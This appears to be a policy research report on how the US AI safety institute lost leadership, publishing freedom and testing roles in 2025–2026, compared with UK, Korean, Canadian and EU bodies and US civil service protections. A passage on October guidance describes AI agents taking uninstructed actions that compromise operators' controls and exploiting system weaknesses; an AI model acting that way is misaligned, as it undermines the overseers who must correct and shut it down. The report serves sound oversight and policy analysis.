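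Being part of NIST gave the institute some protection. NIST is more than 120 years old, does work for many industries and could house the institute without a separate budget line for every need. But being part of NIST also exposed the institute's staff to the cuts of February and March. It also doesn't explain why the institute remained a distinct body, since Lutnick could have moved its staff into NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which already worked on AI.

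The security work is a better explanation. All the institute's tasks in the table were under the same agency and the same secretary, and none had a law behind it. Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risk stayed, while content authentication and the study of existing social harms were dropped, so something about the tasks themselves must have made the difference. But Republicans also associated the dropped tasks with censorship and diversity policy, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of being useful to security agencies from the effect of being free of that association.

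The companies plausibly supported the institute, but their support is harder to date. OpenAI praised CAISI in September 2025, three months after Lutnick had made his decision. Companies had joined the consortium and signed agreements earlier, which shows that they were willing to work with the institute, but not that they lobbied for it. They did stand to gain from it, because CAISI's testers found flaws for them and voluntary testing is easier to accept than a legal requirement. But the industry was divided, and Musk, whose companies had stayed out of the consortium, was leading the cost-cutting drive that threatened the institute's staff.

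The strongest evidence about the decision itself concerns Lutnick, who had both a stated belief in the institute's work and a bureaucratic interest in keeping it. At his confirmation hearing, about three weeks before the reports of mass dismissals, he called NIST an "essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted to set AI standards that the rest of the world would follow, on the model of cybersecurity. A former senior Commerce official told Axios that Lutnick would lose his own "seat at the table" on AI if the institute were weakened. Republican interest in Congress also favored keeping it, since Representative Jay Obernolte was already planning a bill to rename the institute rather than abolish it.

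Most likely, the institute's independence from the order and its place within NIST kept it going for the four and a half months before Lutnick announced a decision, and its security work and access to companies then gave him reasons to keep it. A commerce secretary who disliked the work could have ended it in the same press release, so the outcome depended heavily on one appointee's preferences.

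### The three tests in December 2025

CAISI survived as a legal entity, had funds and was recruiting. In a notice headed *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, NIST invited experts to help deliver the Action Plan as employees or guest researchers. CAISI's legal footing was no firmer than it had been in 2023.

Whether the institute's work survived depended on the task. CAISI was still testing advanced American models for dangerous capabilities with the companies' cooperation, the TRAINS taskforce was still running, and the consortium still existed under its old name. But the mission no longer included work on authenticating content or on social harms, and priorities were shifting towards commerce and rivalry with China. By March 2026, a presentation by NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the American economy first among five focus areas, none of which mentioned safety.

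Influence is the least certain of the three. CAISI clearly affected what companies did, as OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent shows, but no comparable public evidence from 2025 shows that its findings changed a government decision. Its reports on Chinese models supported a view that Lutnick already held, and its results on American models went mainly to the companies that built them, which were free to ignore its advice.

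## Can a position be lost while the same government stays in office?

In 2026 CAISI lost two directors, much of its freedom to publish its findings about AI models, and its leading role in the government's model testing. Trump was president all year, and nobody abolished the centre or took away its funding.

### Two directors in four months

According to NIST, the centre agreed in the spring to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI systems before agencies adopt them. It also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April.

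That month Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. He left within a week, after the White House asked him to resign. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House acted once it realised Burns had worked for the company. Some officials also saw the dispute as the cause, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Neither account attributes that reason to a named official. No statute sets the process for choosing the centre's director or the grounds for dismissal.

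Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had spent much of his career in government, including running the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He came to the centre from a job advising the deputy commerce secretary and left after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on Monday 20 July, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV.

According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a department official said that Fall's appointment had been understood as temporary from the start. If so, the centre had been without a permanent head since Burns left in April. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head only two weeks after NIST (2026) announced his confirmation. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but there was still none on 8 November, 16 weeks later.

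An acting head can keep a small centre like CAISI running, and Raman's other job as NIST's director helped. Trump's June order on model testing required the agencies in charge to consult Commerce through NIST's director. But Raman also had the rest of NIST to manage, and a temporary head is probably in a weak position to argue with the White House about what the centre may publish.

### How other agencies took over the testing

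The centre's public role began to shrink before Fall left. The Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, but by 11 May the announcement had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department and the White House did not immediately explain why, but The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on model testing. The deletion did not itself cancel the agreements, and neither report suggests that the companies withdrew.

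Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave classified cyber testing to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and did not mention CAISI. A White House national security memo published around the same time also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

The Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control testing. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had pushed to give security more weight in evaluating models, and the order was a win for them. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied the administration to preserve the centre's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of new models.

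The dispute arose because models like Anthropic's Mythos, which could carry out cyberattacks, had upset the administration's hands-off approach to AI. In June the government blocked Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, on national security grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later. NDTV does not report that CAISI had a part in either decision, although CAISI is in Lutnick's department.

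In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate how federal agencies report software vulnerabilities. The listed participants included the Commerce and Homeland Security departments but not CAISI, which NDTV took as a sign that the centre had been sidelined. The omission is weaker evidence of this than the June order, because coordinating reports of software flaws is a different job from testing AI models, and Commerce could still draw on CAISI's staff. But CAISI did have relevant experience, having found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent the year before.

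Giving the work to security agencies was not necessarily bad for safety, because the NSA has expertise in cyberattacks and access to classified information. But outsiders can see very little of the June process. In September the administration settled a public records lawsuit with a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project. Cairncross's office nevertheless declined to hand over key documents about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

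### When did CAISI stop publishing?

In the week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research". But CAISI published some work between the two reports, so the halt was narrower than that wording suggests.

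| Date in 2026 | What appeared | Does it assess a particular model? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, dated 8 July | Yes |
| 16 October | Guidance on AI agents that act outside their instructions, written with the NSA and CISA | No |
| 24 November (open for comment) | Draft guide to testing how much a model helps someone do a dangerous task | No |

NDTV's July report mentions published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI evaluated the DeepSeek model in April, before the reported halt, so only the GLM-5.2 assessment conflicts with the halt. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, after officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop, so the assessment cannot have been awaiting publication at that point.

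Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the restriction. Z.ai had no agreement with CAISI that might require confidentiality, and the results were fairly convenient for the administration. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber tasks it was closer to the American frontier, at about the level of an Anthropic model from February. Officials may instead have approved only this report or eased the restriction temporarily. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

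The GLM-5.2 assessment, the last one known, was the only news item on the centre's page in late November. The page did not list an assessment of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model that Moonshot AI had released by July, although CAISI had assessed an earlier Moonshot model in 2025. This suggests that the assessments may have stopped, but it is not conclusive, because NIST's list of AI news also omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, which was published. On this evidence, restrictions began by mid-June and the last known assessment came out on 17 July, three days before Fall's resignation became public.

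The AP says Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, but Senator Budd had already written to the White House about the reported restrictions in June. Neither his letter nor the later questions seem to have produced a public explanation.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But this doesn't require withholding every result, as CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek gave success rates without giving attackers instructions. CAISI had published no report devoted to an American model in 2025, so the halt mainly removed the chance that it would start publishing such reports, just as American models were becoming more dangerous.

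The October guidance shows that CAISSI, as the centre was by then called, could still do work on AI safety in public. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. Actions by an agent that an attacker has tricked do not count, because they are treated as instructed. The guidance advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their systems often, and to be able to shut the agents down quickly.

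The mission that Lutnick gave the centre in 2025 did not mention AI systems escaping human control, so the guidance took CAISI further into one of the main concerns of AI safety. The guidance also drew on the centre's experience of testing advanced models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This is further evidence that the testing had continued, but the centre had stopped publishing its findings about particular models.

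Cairncross, who reportedly imposed the halt, is now leaving. In November Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting national cyber director in his place, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. If model assessments reappear under Davies, the halt was probably Cairncross's preference, and if they don't, others in the administration probably want it too.

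### A third name and a Super Intelligence Force

Trump's order of 29 September made "super intelligence" (SI) the official term for AI but relies on the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, so the new term applies to a simple program that predicts equipment failures as well as to the most advanced models. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than humans.

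Agencies complied quickly. NIST's general page on AI was titled "Super intelligence" by 30 September, and the centre was using its third name by 16 October. This renaming meant less than the one in 2025, when Lutnick announced a new mission with the new name. In late November, NIST still listed essentially the same six tasks for the centre, with "SI" where the earlier text had "AI". The order applied to the whole executive branch, so the new name is not evidence of what Trump thinks of the centre.

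Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department or NIST.

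CAISSI's place in this arrangement is unclear. The Force may use the centre's tests, since it can coordinate agencies without replacing them. But in November the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI and instead issued a statement about the Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

The companies' arrangements could also reduce the centre's role. In the voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights nonprofit, told the AP that this left the purpose of government testing unclear. Private auditors could add to what CAISSI does, but AI companies can limit the auditors' access or stop using them. A government centre that relies on voluntary agreements has a similar weakness, although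 a company may find it more awkward to turn away the government.

### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The account is consistent with the October report that the White House planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices. Both reports may describe the same arrangement, so they should not be counted as two changes.

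Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress any of the centre's findings that embarrass the technology industry, including those about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, criticised the Super Intelligence Force, arguing that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

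Others think that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since the centre had been left out of two major decisions on AI security in the summer. A test result has little effect if nobody who can act on it hears about it, and officials who work alongside the president's advisers are more likely to be heard than officials at NIST.

The critics are right about the risk, but the centre already had little independence. While it was part of the Commerce Department, the White House removed the centre's director in April, had its announcement deleted in May and restricted its publications in June. Informal reporting would make this kind of control easier to exert and harder for outsiders to see. The centre could also lose much of its leadership if the three senior officials move and nobody replaces them.

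By the end of November there was no public sign of the extra money. The AP put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre was still part of NIST and still issuing guidance.

### Why the losses needed no transition

The centre's funding and legal existence stayed the same while its leadership, publications and access to decisions changed. Congress controls its annual appropriation, and closing it would have required a public decision by the commerce secretary. The administration could replace a director or withhold a report with an instruction that it did not have to publish or justify. Even the June order, the most formal of these acts, took work away from CAISI just by assigning it to other agencies.

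This had been possible since 2023, but in 2026 senior officials had a stronger reason to do it. In 2025 CAISI's security work had helped persuade Lutnick to keep the centre. Once models could carry out serious cyberattacks, more powerful officials wanted to control that work themselves. CAISI lost influence partly because its subject had become more important, and that could have happened under any president.

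## How have AI safety institutes in the UK and other countries fared when governments changed?

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has worked under three prime ministers from two parties since 2023. It has changed its name and parent department but kept most of its research, and its budget was growing in late 2026. It has lasted without a law establishing it. But it has never faced a new government that wanted to close it, so its survival is weaker evidence of durability than it looks.

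### A Conservative project under a Labour government

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million, and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. In November, when Sunak hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. According to a January 2024 notice on Wired-Gov, a site that republishes government announcements, the institute's job was to develop what governments need to understand the risks of advanced AI and to govern it. The institute was advertising for one person to lead its tests of cyber misuse and another to lead its tests of "loss of control", in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

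The UK institute kept hiring after Labour won the general election of July 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent department, was asked about appointments made without open competition since the election. In its *Response*, DSIT said that many of its recent appointments of this kind were technical staff for the institute.

Labour had little reason to treat the institute as a Conservative project. Its manifesto went further than Sunak had by promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and ministers would need technical evidence to write those rules. But in the United States, Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order on AI.

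### What the new name changed

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the new remit in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was dealing with through other programmes. It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and Kyle named fraud and child sexual abuse as crimes that AI could enable. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

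The institute's remit still included loss of control. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the government must not ignore these risks.

The institute's later hiring is better evidence of its priorities than a minister's letter, because a minister can name a risk without paying anyone to study it. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that the institute appointed a head of alignment in April 2025, less than two months after the renaming. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In December Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament that possible loss of control over advanced AI "warrants close attention" and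 that the institute's role was to build evidence on such risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a copy of the official record. The AI Security Institute's *Head of Business Operations*, a job advertisement still online in March 2026, lists loss of control alongside weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

Critics saw the new name as a retreat from safety towards national security, The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. They included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Kyle insisted that the work "won't change". Hogarth replied in Fortune (2025) that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security".

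Hogarth's answer was mostly fair, since tests for cyber, chemical and biological misuse had been central from the beginning. But the institute's founding paper of November 2023 had also listed societal impacts, including bias, among the subjects it would evaluate, so people who cared mainly about discrimination lost something. The social research narrowed but continued. The institute's first trends report, in December 2025, included a survey in which a third of UK respondents said they had used AI for emotional support.

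Kyle's announcement also made people suspicious because it came three days after JD Vance spoke dismissively about AI safety in Paris. Kyle may well have wanted to please Washington. If so, he did it by changing the institute's name and dropping its work on bias, while keeping the research that AI safety advocates cared about most.

### Money, staff and published work

The institute's budget and staff figures come from several official sources that do not always count the same things.

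| Period | Money | Staff | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce | No separate count | Taskforce progress reports and the institute's founding paper |
| 2024 | Funded from the sum announced in 2023, with a promise to continue | Roughly 200 officials in February, including the government's AI policy directorate | Inspect, a free set of testing tools, and joint model tests with the US institute |
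| 2025–26 | £240 million allocated for the four years from April 2026 | More than 100 technical staff by March 2026 | First *Frontier AI Trends Report* |
| Since April 2026 | £66 million a year, then an extra £120 million in the October Budget | More than 100 technical staff | Letter to the prime minister on the growing risks from AI |

The 2024 staff figure comes from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The figure includes teams working on regulation and international relations, so the institute was smaller. The later figures count only technical staff, so they cannot show how fast the whole institute grew.

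The £240 million is from DSIT's annual report (2026) and is part of a research budget that runs to March 2030. It averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million that the AI Security Institute gave on its website in June 2026. Labour's original plan would therefore have roughly held the budget steady, before inflation. The increase came in October, when ministers announced the additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million.

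The institute's trends report of December 2025 was its first public analysis of how AI had progressed. It gave combined results from tests of more than 30 advanced models over two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Combining results lets the institute publish what it learns from confidential access without embarrassing any one company, although readers learn less about each model. Inspect may be the institute's longest-lasting product, because several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, and they could keep using it if the British institute closed.

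### A new prime minister and a new department

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and the department rewrote its priorities that December. The new priorities still included the institute, alongside online safety for children, under a heading about technology that people can trust.

The larger disruption came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer and, in one of his first acts, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cyber policy went to the culture department, science to the business department, and AI policy and the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to The Record. This separated work on AI security from cyber policy for the first time. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* puts the institute in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside an AI taskforce. Jonathan Reynolds's new department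 covers science and innovation but does not include the institute.

Members of the House of Lords worried about the disruption of moving it. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a peer who belongs to no party, said any such organisation would take 12 months to settle, or the equivalent of three generations of frontier models. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that DSIT had been "a department that made sense".

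Burnham kept the minister who knew the institute best. Narayan had covered it as a junior minister under Starmer, and on 20 July Burnham made him the first cabinet-level AI minister (Akin Gump, *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister*, 2026). Four months later there was little outward sign of the delay Tarassenko feared, although outsiders cannot see how much staff time the move took. On 30 November the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

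The leadership of the UK's AI Security Institute also changed during 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director early in the year, according to an encyclopedia entry, *AI Security Institute*. By November the directors were Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung gave up her posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September, but stayed on as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances. Nothing public suggests that ministers forced anyone out, whereas the White House forced Collin Burns out of CAISI. De Zoete's appointment also shows that having worked for a Conservative prime minister did not disqualify someone from running the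 institute under Labour.

The best evidence of the institute's influence comes from the end of November. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about the growing risks in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might be close to improving itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* credits this view to his conversations with the institute and the leaders of AI companies. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

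Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said the institute would publish proposals for international standards. In July AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him, in the Financial Times' words. Shortly before the announcement, a cyberattack that he suspected AI tools had enabled hit the Department for Work and Pensions, giving him a second reason to change his mind. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who credits both the attack and the letter for the change.

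Burnham also asked the institute to publish its letter, whereas officials in Washington had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The comparison is a little unfair because the letter supported what Burnham wanted to say, and it is not yet known how he would treat a finding that embarrassed him.

### The law that has not come

The Labour government has not passed the law it promised for the institute. In November 2024 Kyle said that the law would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

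The institute therefore depends on companies choosing to cooperate, and in September 2026 it lost access to new models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies finished their reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Anthropic had also made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. On 12 October Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with the US government and the companies.

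So a foreign government, not a transition in London, caused the institute's most serious known loss of access since 2023. A British law might not have prevented it. Such a law could have required companies to hand over models they wanted to sell in the UK, but companies could then have received contradictory instructions from two governments, and the American government has far more power over American companies.

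In November the Commons committee covering business and science called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses the committee identified. The committee wants a new regulator with power to pause dangerous training and to delay or prohibit deployment, and would keep UK AISI separate as a source of technical evidence. If the government accepts that advice, the law may give the strong powers to the new regulator rather than to UK AISI.

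### Why did the British institute last?

The simplest explanation for the UK institute's survival is that every new government wanted it. The Conservatives founded it, and Labour came to office wanting stricter AI rules than the Conservatives had, so closing it would have saved little money and deprived Labour of evidence for its own policy. Burnham inherited it from his own party. Other features made the institute easier to keep, but each would protect it less well against a hostile government.

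The UK institute's staff did not leave with the ministers, and Hogarth, whom Sunak's government had chosen, was still chair in June 2026. When the institute was founded, Sunak's government also promised to hold its funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the need continued, and Labour's settlement runs to 2030. Neither promise is law, and a chancellor can reopen a settlement, but multi-year funding lets officials hire people and plan research without waiting for a yearly vote on whether to continue the programme.

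Special terms helped the institute compete with AI companies for staff. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security Researcher* advertisement offers a mid-level recruit £105,000 to £115,000, made up of a £55,805 base salary and a "technical talent allowance". Hiring is quicker too. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Civil service law normally requires open competition but allows exceptions. From 2024 the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, let the institute fill certain kinds of technical post without a competition, provided it interviewed candidates thoroughly and reported what it had done.

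These hiring terms could also make the institute easier to shrink. The head of testing, appointed in April 2025, was approved for 24 months, according to the commission's record. A government that wanted a smaller institute could let such appointments expire without dismissing anybody. If it also withdrew the allowance, many of the remaining specialists would probably leave for companies that pay more.

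UK AISI's access to models also helps explain its survival. Companies let it test their systems before release, and ministers who closed it would lose information that no other British body could easily obtain. The companies benefit too, because its testers have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

The US institute, CAISI, lacks the UK institute's multi-year funding and cross-party origin, and the 2025 cuts made it less certain that its staff would stay. US agencies also have some special hiring powers, so pay and recruitment probably explain less of the difference. Both institutes had access to companies, but this did not stop CAISI from losing influence in 2026.

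### South Korea, Canada and the European Union

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and parliament impeached him within two weeks. On 26 December, parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and the government to fund it. The act took effect in January 2026.

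South Korea's institute continued after Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the presidential election of June 2025. This is weak evidence that a law can protect an institute through a change of party, because Lee's party had voted for the AI Basic Act and held the majority in the parliament that passed it. The act says that the minister "may" operate the institute, which gives it a legal basis without guaranteeing its existence. Public evidence in English about the institute's budget and its influence on Lee's government is thin, so only its legal survival is reasonably clear.

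Canada had a milder transition, like the change from Starmer to Burnham. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, which per year is less than a tenth of UK AISI's funding. The institute has no basis in statute, and the AI bill that Trudeau's government had proposed died when he suspended parliament in January 2025. Mark Carney, also a Liberal, became prime minister that March and won an election the next month. He appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who wanted to put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on using AI. The institute kept going, and in July 2025 it joined a British-led fund for alignment research. The record since then is too sparse to show whether the institute affects Canadian decisions.

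The European Union's AI Office has the firmest legal position of any of these bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office by its own decision in January 2024, but the AI Act, which came into force that August, gives the office duties that the Commission cannot remove on its own. The act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, and the office does that work. It can demand documents, test models and, since August 2026, seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies could withdraw from an agreement with UK AISI or CAISI, but they cannot withdraw from the office's supervision.

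A new Commission began its term in December 2024, with Henna Virkkunen as the new commissioner in charge of technology. The office continued, but Ursula von der Leyen remained the Commission's president, so this was not much of a test either. To repeal the office's duties, the Commission would have to propose a new law and win the agreement of the European Parliament and most member governments. It could weaken the office far more easily by understaffing it or choosing not to use its powers. By December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only about four months, too short a time to judge how willing it is to do so.

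### The international network drops "safety"

In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. By the end of 2025 neither the American nor the British institute had "safety" in its name. That December the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator.

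The new name describes what the members can still do together, which is develop and compare ways of testing models. It also suited an American administration that had told CAISI to oppose foreign regulation, since a network devoted to measurement does not commit its members to any rules. The United States stayed in, and the other members may have thought that was worth giving up the old name. There is little public evidence about how much joint testing the network has done since the change.

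## What protects a US official who works on AI from dismissal?

No statute protected Collin Burns when the White House asked him to resign as CAISI's director. An engineer at the same centre is harder to dismiss. How much harder depends on how the government hired the engineer, how long ago, and whether the job counts as influencing policy.

### The ordinary rules

Most civil servants belong to the competitive service, meaning they were hired through open competition under rules set by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The excepted service covers jobs that agencies fill in other ways, including those of lawyers, some specialists and political staff. Career staff in the excepted service can also earn protection from dismissal, but it often takes longer. The Department of Commerce's *Employment in the Excepted Service* (2017) set a two-year trial period for these posts, compared with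 the usual one-year probation in the competitive service.

Once employees have finished probation, an agency that wants to dismiss them for misconduct or poor performance must normally give 30 days' written notice with reasons, let them reply, and issue a written decision. They can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that Congress created in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, and then to a federal appeals court.

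Probationers have much less protection. They can usually appeal to the board only on narrow grounds, such as dismissal over party politics, although they can also complain of discrimination or retaliation for whistleblowing. In April 2025 Trump reversed the default, so a probationer's job now ends unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest.

A term appointment lasts for a fixed period of more than a year. After the first year, term employees in the competitive service can usually contest a dismissal that comes before the end date, but they cannot contest the appointment ending on schedule. In the excepted service, most people need two years in the job before they can appeal a dismissal, so a two-year term can end just as they gain that right. Political appointees never gain the right to appeal.

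Agencies follow different rules for a reduction in force, the government's term for abolishing jobs to save money or reorganise. Under the long-standing regulations, the agency groups similar jobs within one part of the organisation and ranks their holders by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings. The lowest-ranked lose their jobs first, normally with 60 days' notice, but the ranking protects nobody if the agency abolishes every job in the unit. Employees who lose their jobs can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board on the ground that the agency broke the rules or had no genuine reason for the cut, but the board will not overrule a genuine reorganisation.

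An AI office at NIST might employ three people in the competitive service: an engineer with six years in government, an engineer hired nine months ago, and a specialist 18 months into a two-year term.

| Person | If the agency alleges poor work | If the agency abolishes the job |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, six years | Notice, a chance to reply and a full appeal | 60 days' notice, a high ranking and an appeal |
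| Engineer, nine months | Short written notice and an appeal on narrow grounds only | 60 days' notice, a lower ranking and an appeal |
| Specialist on a two-year term | Notice, a chance to reply and a full appeal, but nothing to contest when the term ends | 60 days' notice, the lowest ranking and an appeal |

Recent hires are better protected against a formal layoff than against individual dismissal, so an agency that wants to shrink quickly has a reason to dismiss its probationary employees one by one, as agencies did in 2025. This put the US AI Safety Institute at particular risk, because most of its staff were still on probation. The institute is only about three years old, so an engineer there with six years in government must have earned some of that time before joining, but all six years count toward job protection.

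These rules protect officials' jobs and pay, but not the work they do. An agency can generally move them to other duties at the same grade without giving them a right to appeal. Officials who resign under pressure usually lose their appeal unless they can prove that the agency forced them out.

### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

Trump created Schedule F on 21 October 2020, two weeks before he lost the presidential election. It was for career jobs that influence policy, and officials moved into it would have lost their right to the dismissal procedures, according to OPM's *Instructions Implementing Schedule F* (2020). Biden revoked it on 22 January 2021, before any agency had moved staff into it. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career* quotes Biden's objection that it would provide "a pathway to burrow political appointees into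 the civil service".

Another president could restore the Schedule F order as easily as Biden had revoked it, so Biden's Office of Personnel Management also issued a regulation, *Upholding Civil Service Protections and Merit System Principles* (2024), which took effect that May. The regulation let career employees keep the protections they had earned even if an agency moved their jobs into a category like Schedule F.

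Trump restored the category on his first day back in office and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career, but OPM still had to replace Biden's regulation. It proposed a new rule in April 2025 and published the final version in February 2026. About 94 per cent of public comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). Agencies must consider comments but need not follow the majority.

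The first jobs moved on 3 June 2026, more than 16 months after Trump returned to office. Deciding which jobs to include may have caused some of the delay, but the 2024 rule probably caused much of it. Biden took only two days to revoke an order that was not backed by a regulation.

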